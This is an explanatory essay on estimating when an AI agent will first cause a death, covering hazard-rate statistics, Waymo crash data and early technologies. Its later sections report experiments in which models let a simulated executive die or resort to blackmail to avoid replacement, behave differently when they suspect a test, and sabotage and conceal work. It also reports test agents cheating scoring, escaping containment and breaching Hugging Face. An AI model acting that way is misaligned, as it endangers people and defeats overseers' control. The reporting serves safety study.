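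Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, notes that some risks make more sense as the risk of a one-time event, such as an invention, than as a yearly rate. Gan's model includes both kinds. State hazard builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in use, while step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. The same distinction could apply to agents. If each major release carried a 1 percent chance of leading to a death through some new kind of mistake, four releases a year would carry a yearly risk of about 3.9 percent. Halving the pace of releases would roughly halve the yearly risk, but the risk over the next eight releases would stay the same. If the risk came instead from the hours that agents run, slower releases would reduce it only if they led people to use agents less or made the agents safer.

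A forecaster also has to decide when to stop counting the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) counts hazard only until AI development reaches a certain level, assuming that the danger ends there, for example because an advanced AI that is still under control helps make its successors safe. The risk of ordinary accidents with agents has no comparable end point.

### When the hazard is uncertain

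Forecasters don't know the yearly hazard, and compounding an average of the possible values overstates the risk over many years. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that agents are dangerous, with a hazard of 20 percent a year, and a 90 percent chance that they are fairly safe, with a hazard of 0.2 percent. The average hazard is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 2.18 percent, which compounds to about 36 percent over 20 years. Compounding each hazard separately and then averaging the results with the same weights gives about 13 percent.

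The correct method is to compound each hazard separately and average the results. If agents are dangerous, the first death is almost certain to happen within 20 years, with a probability of about 99 percent. If they are safe, the probability is about 4 percent. The answer is then

0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 4% ≈ 13%

The dangerous case can never contribute more than 10 percentage points to the total, because it has only a 10 percent chance of being true. Compounding the average ignores this limit. It applies the same 2.18 percent in the twentieth year as in the first, even though 19 years without a death would be very surprising if agents were dangerous. The effect on the median is even larger, with compounding the average putting it about 31 years away instead of the correct figure of about 294.

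In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998), Sozou used the same reasoning to explain why people and animals discount distant rewards as they do. An animal that stores food risks losing it to a thief. If the hazard of theft is known and constant, the value of the store should fall exponentially with time. If the hazard is uncertain, the animal should weight each possible rate by its probability (*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*), and the value then falls more slowly. For one distribution of possible hazards with an average of *k*, the chance that the food is still there after time *t* is 1/(1 + *kt*). With an average hazard of 2 percent a year, the median time to a theft would be 50 years under this distribution, compared with 35 years if the hazard were known to be 2 percent.

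Each quiet year should also change the forecaster's mind about which case is true. Bayes' theorem gives the new probabilities. After one year, the dangerous case has had an 80 percent chance of producing no death and the safe case a 99.8 percent chance, so the dangerous case has become a little less likely. The estimate for the following year falls with it:

| Quiet years so far | Probability that agents are dangerous | Estimated risk for the next year |
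|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.18% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 1.82% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.90% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.44% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.23% |

In this example, the estimate has changed but the agents have not become safer. Vaupel and Yashin describe a similar illusion in groups of people in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985). Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out, which looks as if each were gradually reforming. But the same pattern would appear if there were two kinds of prisoner, each with a constant risk of reoffending, because those at high risk tend to reoffend early and drop out of the group. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, found this effect in the air conditioning of a fleet of jets. The failure rate seemed to fall over time in the pooled records because it differed between planes, although it was constant for each plane.

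A year without a death is weaker evidence of a low hazard if exposure was low. Growth in the hazard also counteracts the fall in the estimate. If both hazards in the example double every year, the estimated hazard rises from 2.18 percent to about 4 percent after three years without a death. A forecaster who doubled the average each year and ignored the absence of deaths would get 17 percent. *Heterogeneity in populations and the paradoxes of survival* (Finkelstein and Cha, 2025) describes a similar result for human mortality. In its model, each person's risk of death grows exponentially with age, but frailer people die first, so the death rate among survivors grows more slowly and eventually levels off.

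For a forecast of the coming year, the average of 2.18 percent is exactly the right probability. It becomes misleading once a forecaster compounds it over decades, because the true hazard is most likely less than a tenth of that, and nobody in the example thinks it is 2.18 percent. Bates warns in *Dissolving AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates of AI risk span several orders of magnitude, which is right for the compounded forecast but too strong for the one-year forecast.

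### Hazard rates in published risk estimates

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, proposes that the US government limit the existential risk each leading AI company may cause, for example to 1 percent a month, as estimated by outside assessors. In its worked example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. That is a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or an average monthly hazard of 7.7 percent. Regulation might lower the probability to 40 percent. Spread over three companies and 18 months, that is about 0.95 percent per company per month, close to the proposed limit. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the same total risk would allow only about 0.6 percent per company per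 month.

The AI Futures Project offers these numbers only as examples and says it is highly uncertain about the inputs. It expects less risk early on than later, so it would set the maximum for any single month above the average. It admits that the scheme depends on assessors making accurate estimates under pressure from the companies. A takeover is a very different event from a first death, so these rates are unsuitable as a starting hazard for agent-caused deaths.

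A reader can also calculate yearly hazards from published probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 1 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100, if AI progresses rapidly. A catastrophe here means one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If none has happened by 2030, the chance of reaching 2050 without one is 0.95/0.99, which implies a hazard of about 0.21 percent a year. From 2050 to 2100 the hazard is about 0.11 percent a year. These hazards are rough because the median answers for different dates may come from different experts. Prediction markets with a series of deadlines allow the same calculation, and *The curve of AI death* compares the resulting curve to the yields on bonds of different lengths.

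The longest-running argument about such rates concerns nuclear war. The cryptographer Martin Hellman puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at around 1 percent a year. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he reaches this estimate by ruling out higher and lower rates. At 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through 60 years without a war would be less than 1 in 500. At 0.1 percent, current policies would be expected to last about 1,000 years before a war, which he finds implausible given the number of crises so far. In *An existential discussion* (2021), an exchange with the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, he concludes that a child born today may well have less than even odds of living out a natural life without a nuclear war.

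Hellman acknowledges that the yearly risk has varied greatly, with a peak during the Cuban missile crisis. He uses a constant rate because nobody can tell when the next crises will come. This is reasonable for a long period, since the cumulative risk depends only on the average rate over that period. The larger problem is the uncertainty in his estimate, which he puts at 0.3 to 3 percent a year. Over 80 years, the lower end gives a cumulative risk of about 21 percent and the upper end about 91 percent, so whether the odds are worse than even depends on where in that range the true rate lies.

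Cerf agrees that the risk is unacceptable but objects to putting a number on it. He argues that people can twist quantitative estimates to support whatever conclusion they want, that many readers find the mathematics confusing, and that some would dispute any figure. He would rather describe the times when luck prevented a nuclear war, such as when the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo and someone talked him down. Hellman's range is wide enough to give some support to the worry about twisting. But a forecaster can't tell from a list of near misses whether the median date is ten years away or two hundred, and anyone who names a date has assumed a yearly risk, even if they don't state it.

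Assumptions are easier to correct when someone has written them down. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent working on a task has a constant hazard of failing, because every further step is another chance to go wrong. He withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton analysed the data with a more flexible statistical model and found that the hazard fell over the course of a task for every AI model. Hamilton studied failed tasks rather than deaths, but the correction matters most where failures are rare. With a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds half the time at ten-hour tasks would succeed 99 percent of the time at tasks of up to about nine minutes. If the hazard falls at roughly the rate Hamilton found, the limit is about half a minute.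 A third statistical model fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a limit about 20 times longer than his, and Ord says the data don't show which of the two is right.

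## Estimating the rate when the event has not yet happened

A forecaster normally estimates a rate by dividing the number of past events by the exposure. If there have been no events, the answer is zero, however short the record. Cut the Knot's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that after a few failed attempts, this calculation would imply that success is impossible. An AI agent that ran for one hour and an airline that flew for fifty years would have the same estimated rate if neither had killed anyone.

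A forecaster can use a record without deaths to put an upper limit on the rate. With stronger assumptions, they can also estimate the probability of a death in the coming year, but the estimate depends heavily on how they measure exposure and on what else they know.

### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times and no patient has died. The risk of death could easily be 1 percent, because a surgeon with that risk would get through 100 operations without a death about 37 percent of the time. It is very unlikely to be 10 percent, because at that risk only about one in 38,000 series of 100 operations would pass without a death.

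By convention, statisticians set the limit at the risk that would leave a 5 percent chance of a record this good. If the risk per operation is *p* and there have been *n* operations, they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

For the surgeon, the limit is about 3 percent. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. If almost nobody dies from similar operations, the true risk is probably far lower, so the limit doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 3 percent.

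The limit applies to each unit of exposure, so it becomes less reassuring as exposure grows. If agents had worked for a billion hours without killing anyone, the limit would be three deaths per billion hours. If they worked ten billion hours the next year, a rate at the limit would produce 30 deaths.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this method to self-driving cars. The number of miles they must cover without a death is *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death and *C* is the confidence level, here 95 percent. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would therefore have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take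 about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars killed people at the human rate, measuring their rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. If they were 20 percent safer than human drivers, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them.

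*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and others like it use the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters for a fleet with only a few fatal crashes, where an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 4.7/*n* after one crash, 6.3/*n* after two and 7.8/*n* after three. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the bell curve, and has little effect on the 8.8 billion, because the bell curve is a good approximation for 96 deaths.

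### From a limit to a probability

To get a probability for next year, a forecaster also needs a starting belief about the rate. Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every possible value of the probability was equally likely at the start. Under his rule of succession, an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials has a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. He applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day.

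If an event has not happened in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that it will happen in the next one. If each year counts as a trial, two years without a death give a 25 percent chance of at least one in the third. The chance for that same year rises to 32 percent if each month counts as a trial, and to 33 percent if each day does. *Survival Times and Probabilities* objects that units of time are arbitrary and shouldn't change the answer.

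Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, proposed a version that avoids this problem. If nothing has happened in a period *T*, the chance that the event happens in the next period *t* is

*P* = 1 − 1/(1 + *t*/*T*)

Under the new version of Laplace's rule, after two years without the event, the chance that it happens in the third is 33 percent, whether the forecaster counts in years or seconds. The blog Entropic Thoughts notes that the original rule gives nearly the same answer if the steps are short enough. Under the new version, the median wait always equals the time already passed without the event. After two years, the median is two more years, with a 10 percent chance of waiting more than 18 further years.

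### Which clock to use

The formula works equally well with miles or agent-hours in place of years, but the answers can be very different. Suppose exposure doubles every year, so that agents worked one unit of hours in the first year and two in the second, and will work four in the third. Measured in agent-hours, the period without a death is three units long and the coming year is four, so the chance of a death in the coming year is 4/7, or 57 percent.

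| Quiet years so far | Chance for the next year, counting years | Chance for the next year, counting exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 33% | 57% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% |

When exposure doubles every year, each new year contains slightly more of it than all the earlier years together. A forecaster who counts exposure will therefore never put the chance of a death in the next year below 50 percent, however long nothing happens, while one who counts years will lower the estimate each year. Counting exposure is better if every hour of an agent's work carries a similar risk, and counting years is better if the risk comes from something that happens at a steady pace, such as a yearly change of software.

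Forecasters also have to decide when the record starts. Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model work through a task in many steps, appeared in the spring of 2023. If the record starts then, the absence of deaths through late 2026 gives about a 22 percent chance of one in the following year. A forecaster who thinks only agents since the start of 2025 resemble today's would get about 35 percent.

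### What the formulas leave out

These formulas use only the length of the record. If a chess program on a computer with no network connection and a robot arm next to an assembly line have both run for two years without killing anyone, the formula gives each a 33 percent chance of killing somebody in the third year. This is absurd for the chess program, because nothing it does can reach a human body. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes a similar objection to the sunrise calculation. The rule treats all possible rates as equally plausible, but people who know how the sun works have good reasons not to.

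Ignoring the physical facts can also make the estimate too low. If a hospital has let agents draft letters for two years and now lets them set drug doses, the two years without a death are weak evidence about the risk in the next year.

Laplace's rule also gives zero probability to the claim that the event will never happen, however long the record without one, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses. A forecaster can avoid this by giving that claim some probability at the start. If a forecaster begins with a 50 percent chance that a system cannot kill anyone, and otherwise follows Laplace, two years without a death raise that chance to 75 percent. The risk for the third year is then about 6 percent instead of 25 percent.

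Tom Davidson developed another remedy, which he called semi-informative priors, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to estimate when AI would match humans in all areas, which also has no precedent. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* explains the basic idea. Laplace's rule gives the event a 50 percent chance on the first trial, which is usually much too high for something unprecedented. The forecaster should instead choose a lower first-trial probability, based on similar past cases or common sense, and reduce it with each trial in which the event does not happen.

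If the probability on the first trial is 1/*N*, a simple version of the method gives 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* trials without the event. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the first year of widespread agents carried a 1 in 50 chance of an agent-caused death. After two years without one, the estimate for the third year is 1 in 52, or 1.9 percent, and it would take 50 such years to halve the original estimate. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of *N*. This is a weakness if the choice is a guess, but two years without a death are weak evidence about an event that was unlikely anyway. Davidson also tried several definitions of a trial, such as a year or a given increase in research, which at least makes the choice of definition explicit.

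### Driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis are a good test of these methods because the company publishes its mileage. Its competitors don't, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The total was 127 million nine months earlier, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). The weekly distance has not grown as fast as the total. The taxis drove roughly 50 million miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026, in line with the over 4 million miles a week that the company reported in both March and June.

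Three fatal crashes are known to have involved a driverless Waymo, in San Francisco, Tempe and Dallas. The taxi didn't appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The Dallas crash happened in August 2026, in a city outside the five areas, so it doesn't belong in a calculation based on the 271.3 million miles. There may since have been a fourth fatal crash. In November a car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix, and the car's driver was in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

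The crashes in San Francisco and Tempe give Waymo a rate of 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, regardless of fault. With only two events, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7. The comparable figure for human drivers is the rate of fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. Driverless Future criticises Kalra and Paddock for missing this distinction, and its own figures imply about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo's interval extends well above and well below that rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

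The human rate also isn't directly comparable with Waymo's, because it counts crashes, while Waymo's counts the company's vehicles involved in crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, so Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes should be compared with a human rate somewhat higher than one per 100 million miles. For crashes that are the taxi's fault, one per 100 million is roughly the right comparison, because most crashes have one driver mainly to blame. It is a little too high because a pedestrian or cyclist is at fault in some crashes.

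Waymo has no known at-fault fatal crash. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit on the rate of 3/271.3 million, or 1.1 per 100 million miles. This is slightly above the human rate of about one, so the record alone does not quite show that Waymo's taxis cause fatal crashes less often than human drivers do. At 4 million miles a week, the upper limit would mean more than two such crashes a year.

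To estimate when the first at-fault death will happen, a forecaster has to assume a rate. The table uses the human rate, one fifth of it, and one twentieth of it. One fifth roughly matches Waymo's record on injuries, since the company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes and the independent IIHS study found 81 percent fewer over about 50 million miles. One twentieth matches the company's figure of 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The waiting times are based on the taxis continuing to drive 4 million miles a week.

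| At-fault fatal crashes per 100 million miles | Chance of none in 271.3 million miles | Average wait | Median wait | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about the human rate) | 7% | 6 months | 4 months | 88% |
| 0.2 (one fifth) | 58% | 2.4 years | 1.7 years | 34% |
| 0.05 (one twentieth) | 87% | 9.6 years | 6.7 years | 10% |

A forecaster who at first found the three rates equally likely would now give the human rate a probability of only about 4 percent, because it fits the record badly, and the lowest rate 57 percent. Averaging the last column with these probabilities as weights gives a chance of about 22 percent within a year. Sevilla and Erdil's formula, which uses no information about injuries, gives 43 percent when applied to miles and about 14 percent when applied to the years since Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.

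More taxis would shorten all the waits. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. If mileage grew steadily in proportion to the fleet and then levelled off, the median wait at the lowest rate would fall from 6.7 years to about two.

### Choosing among the rates

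The figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes is weaker evidence about deaths than it looks. It implies that Waymo's taxis were in three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Two of the three were presumably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. Only a small share of human drivers' serious crashes are fatal, so a forecaster can't assume that Waymo has also reduced fatal crashes by 95 percent. Three crashes are too few to tell whether the high share of fatal ones is due to chance.

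There is better evidence that Waymo is rarely at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, somebody else ran into the Waymo, usually from behind. If Waymo were at fault in the other six, and the same share applied to fatal crashes, its rate of at-fault fatal crashes would be about 0.06 per 100 million miles. That is close to the lowest rate in the table, but it is based on two fatal crashes and on Waymo's own descriptions of the other crashes.

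A taxi can also be at fault without hitting anyone. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not allowed to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerved around it and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain. If one of them had died, many people would have called it the first death caused by a driverless taxi's mistake. But Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not have included the death, because it leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo vehicle.

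Waymo also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is the sort of additional evidence that Kalra and Paddock recommended, because it doesn't require anyone to die. But the test included only crashes that human drivers had caused, so it couldn't show how often the software would make mistakes that people seldom make, such as parking in a freeway lane.

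All of these calculations also assume that past miles resemble future ones. Lorenzo Strigini, a safety researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), notes that RAND's argument holds only if the car and the way people use it both stay the same. Waymo has changed both. According to the Los Angeles Times, its reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. This suggests that old miles make the current software look worse than it is. But part of the fall may come from a change in reporting rules. IIHS notes that until 2025, companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot.

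New kinds of driving could raise the risk. Waymo's comparisons use ordinary streets because it has driven few freeway miles, and the cities in its data get almost no snow. In November 2026, three of its taxis drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The state's motor vehicle department called such incidents an immediate threat because workers were in the zones, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega. The 271.3 million miles contain little information about that danger. They also include many miles in empty cars, where no passenger can die. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

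Several years ago, when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, the safety engineer Koopman called its claim to be saving lives "hype" in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. He calculated that Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to match the average American driver, which would take about 20 years at that pace. Waymo now gives ten times as many rides, and at 4 million miles a week it would have passed 300 million miles in August 2026.

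Koopman was therefore much too pessimistic about the mileage, although he based his calculation on the current rate and expected some growth. His statistical point still holds. Waymo has not met his condition of no deaths, regardless of fault, because of the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. After two fatal crashes, Waymo would need a total of about 630 million miles without a third to show a rate below one per 100 million miles, and it would reach that total in early 2028. Koopman also warned that a software update can introduce a new defect, and that the average American driver is an easy standard because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars.

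### First deaths in earlier technologies

Nobody publishes a figure for AI agents comparable to Waymo's mileage. A forecaster could instead look at how long other technologies were in use before they killed someone. *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* (Goedecke, June 2025) compares language models with trains and planes. The first public passenger locomotive began service in 1825, and the first railway disaster with mass casualties came 17 years later, when a train to Paris derailed, killing at least 50 passengers. The first passenger flight was in May 1908, and 11 years later a plane to Milan broke up in the air, killing all 12 passengers.

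Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the same delays would put the first mass-casualty disaster from a language model between about 2033 and 2039. But a first death can come much sooner than a disaster. Thomas Selfridge, an American army officer, died in September 1908 when a plane flown by Orville Wright crashed with him on board, four months after the first passenger flight. A forecaster who used the eleven-year delay to predict the first death would have overestimated the wait by a factor of more than 30.

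The longer delay in aviation also has a physical explanation. Wright's plane carried two people, so no crash could kill twelve passengers until someone built a larger plane and filled it. The eleven years therefore partly reflect how long it took aircraft to get bigger. This has no obvious equivalent for software, which can run in thousands of copies within days of its release.

Delays to a first death vary even more. William Huskisson, a British politician, was killed by a locomotive in 1830, five years after the service that Goedecke starts from, and he may not have been the first person to die on the railways. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, about 18 years before Robert Williams's death at Ford. If agents were a random addition to these three technologies, there would be a one in four chance that their delay would be the longest, which would put the first agent-caused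 death after 2041, counting from Auto-GPT. This calculation leaves out the years since 2023 that have passed without such a death, which make a long delay somewhat more likely.

Agents are not a random addition to these cases, though, because trains, planes and factory robots are heavy machines that can kill anyone who gets in their way, while most agents can only affect software. The three cases are also easy to find because the deaths became famous, and such a list leaves out technologies that never killed anyone. The starting dates are debatable too. Goedecke calls ChatGPT the first publicly available language model, but OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019. Counting from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 would increase the delay before Selfridge's death from four months to almost five years.

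The number of people exposed also differed. Only a few people flew as passengers in 1908, and one of them died almost at once because early planes were extremely dangerous. Agents have worked for far more hours without a known agent-caused death, which is good evidence that their risk per hour is much lower than that of those planes, but only weak evidence that they will never kill anyone. The railways, for example, ran for 17 years before the disaster near Paris.

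## The steps between an AI's action and a death

Trains and planes are poor guides to agents, so a forecaster may do better to estimate separately each step that has to happen before an agent kills someone. The expected number of agent-caused deaths in a year is the product of five numbers:

*D* = *E* × *a* × *r* × *u* × *k*

Here *E* is the exposure, the number of tasks people give to agents in a year; *a* is the chance that an agent takes a harmful, unsanctioned action during a task; *r* is the chance that this action reaches something physical, such as a machine or a patient's treatment; *u* is the chance that nobody stops it in time; and *k* is the chance that it then kills someone. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

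The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people give agents 10 billion tasks a year, and agents take a harmful unsanctioned action in 1 task in 100,000. That makes 100,000 such actions a year. If 1 in 1,000 of them reaches something physical, 100 remain. If people or other safeguards stop nine in ten of those, 10 remain. If 1 in 100 of these is fatal, the hazard is 0.1 expected deaths a year, which gives about a 9.5 percent chance of a first death in the coming year.

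There are good data for almost none of these steps:

| Step | What data exist |
|---|---|
| Exposure | No public total comparable to Waymo's mileage, although the companies that run the models could count tasks |
| Harmful unsanctioned action | Simulations, safety tests and a few incidents, with rates that differ by a factor of thousands |
| Reaches something physical | No rate, and the answer depends on which machines and people an agent can affect |
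| Nobody stops it | Single cases in which a person did or didn't stop an agent, but no rate |
| Kills someone | Statistics for car crashes and some other accidents, but not for accidents that agents start |

A forecaster should also multiply separately for each kind of work and then add the results. Hospitals and factories might set up their agents carefully enough to make harmful actions ten times rarer there than elsewhere. Since most of the physical danger is in such places, using the average rate for all agents would make the answer almost ten times too high. If harmful actions were ten times more common there, the answer would be too low.

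### A simulated killing

The best-known evidence on the second step is Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" experiment of June 2025, which tested 16 models from several developers. Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces much of the design. Each model worked as an email agent for a fictional company, with access to the company's messages and tools for acting on them. In the most extreme scenario, the model's instructions were to promote American interests, and the emails it read showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace it with a model that had different goals.

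Johnson then got trapped in a server room at 67°C with too little oxygen. An automated system was going to call the emergency services in 30 seconds. The model had a code that would cancel the call and a warning that cancelling it could affect the safety of anyone inside. Axios wrote that the models could have called for help, which understates what they did, because the call would have gone out automatically unless a model acted to prevent it.

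Anthropic published results for ten models, with 100 runs each. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.6 in 93 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90. Claude Opus 4 did so in 65, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22, GPT-4.5 in 7, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. On average, the ten models cancelled the call in 59 percent of runs.

Anthropic left out any model that cancelled the call in more than 1 percent of runs in a control version, where the model had no reason to want Johnson dead. For the ten published models, the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals therefore explain nearly all of the cancellations. The exclusion also implies that at least one other model sometimes cancelled the call without a motive, presumably because it misunderstood the situation. That result got much less attention, but it also matters for forecasting.

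*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Anthropic's researchers calling the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". They acknowledged that they had forced models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real work usually offers other options, such as writing to a colleague. They also thought that putting all the important facts together might have prompted the models to use them all. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real case of this behaviour.

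The main problem with using 59 percent as *a* in the multiplication is that *a* is the chance that a dangerous situation arises during a task, multiplied by the chance that the model does harm in that situation. Anthropic measured only the second chance, in a situation its researchers had built to produce failures. If once in every billion tasks an agent gained power over the life of someone who was about to replace it, 10 billion tasks would produce ten such situations and, at 59 percent, about six cancelled calls. The experiment does show that safety training in 2025 did not reliably prevent such an act.

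The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks the artificial setting is not very reassuring. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), he points out that the models misbehaved less when they suspected a test, so they might behave worse in real use. Willison quotes a similar finding from the blackmail version of the experiment, in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. Salib also argues that such situations will be common because companies often replace their models. Companies do replace models often, but they seldom leave the old model in control of a manager's emergency calls.

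### Newer models in the same room

In later replications, results varied widely by model. *From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong post, tested 22 models, ten of them in the trapped-executive scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cancelled the call in at most 1 percent of runs, even when told that nobody would review their actions. Kimi K2.6 cancelled it in 4 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 in every run.

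Small changes to the instructions also made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro cancelled the call in 91 percent of runs with the standard instructions, but in 10 to 13 percent when the instructions included a warning not to jeopardise human safety. Any single rate for "AI agents" therefore depends on which models people use and what instructions they give. Even when a model made no cancellations in 100 runs, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent, by the rule of three.

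The newest models may also have recognized the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test, and a commenter on the post suggested that this might explain the low rates. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small replication of the blackmail and espionage scenarios in which every model refused to do harm, and concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

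Anthropic's later work supports some of this suspicion. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame the original failures mainly on safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. When they trained a model on thousands of scenarios resembling the test, its score improved but its behaviour in other kinds of tests did not, so the score became a worse guide to its general behaviour. They say Anthropic used this method for only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

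Kutasov and colleagues got better results with another method, training a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations look nothing like the trapped executive scenario, yet they improved the score just as much with a small fraction of the data, and also improved behaviour in other tests. Anthropic's companion article, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original evaluation. Some of the progress is therefore probably real, at least for Anthropic's models.

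Models still fail in new ways when they are tested in new scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put each of 12 models in charge of a simulated research project that it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but they almost always told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would make models fail, and they warn that the rates are only a rough guide.

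### The incidents of 2026

In the simulations nobody outside could get hurt. In July 2026, however, agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability.

In the largest case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, over several days. OpenAI was testing the agents with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents started out trying to cheat the test's scoring system. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI testing organisation METR, examined how they came to coordinate the attack. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 took part.

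AI agents copied private code from Hugging Face, but *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports no physical harm. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

The seven hundred agents shared information and had a common reason to misbehave, so for estimating a rate they are closer to one event than to 700. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes the security adviser Ben Bernstein, who traces the incident to roughly 200 test tasks that were impossible to complete.

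Bernstein's explanation also makes the Anthropic experiment seem a little closer to ordinary work. In both cases the agents had no legitimate way to reach their goal, and neither did the assistant that deleted a stranger from the waitlist for a gym class. Few agents will control an emergency call, but people will often ask them for things that are sold out, fully booked or forbidden.

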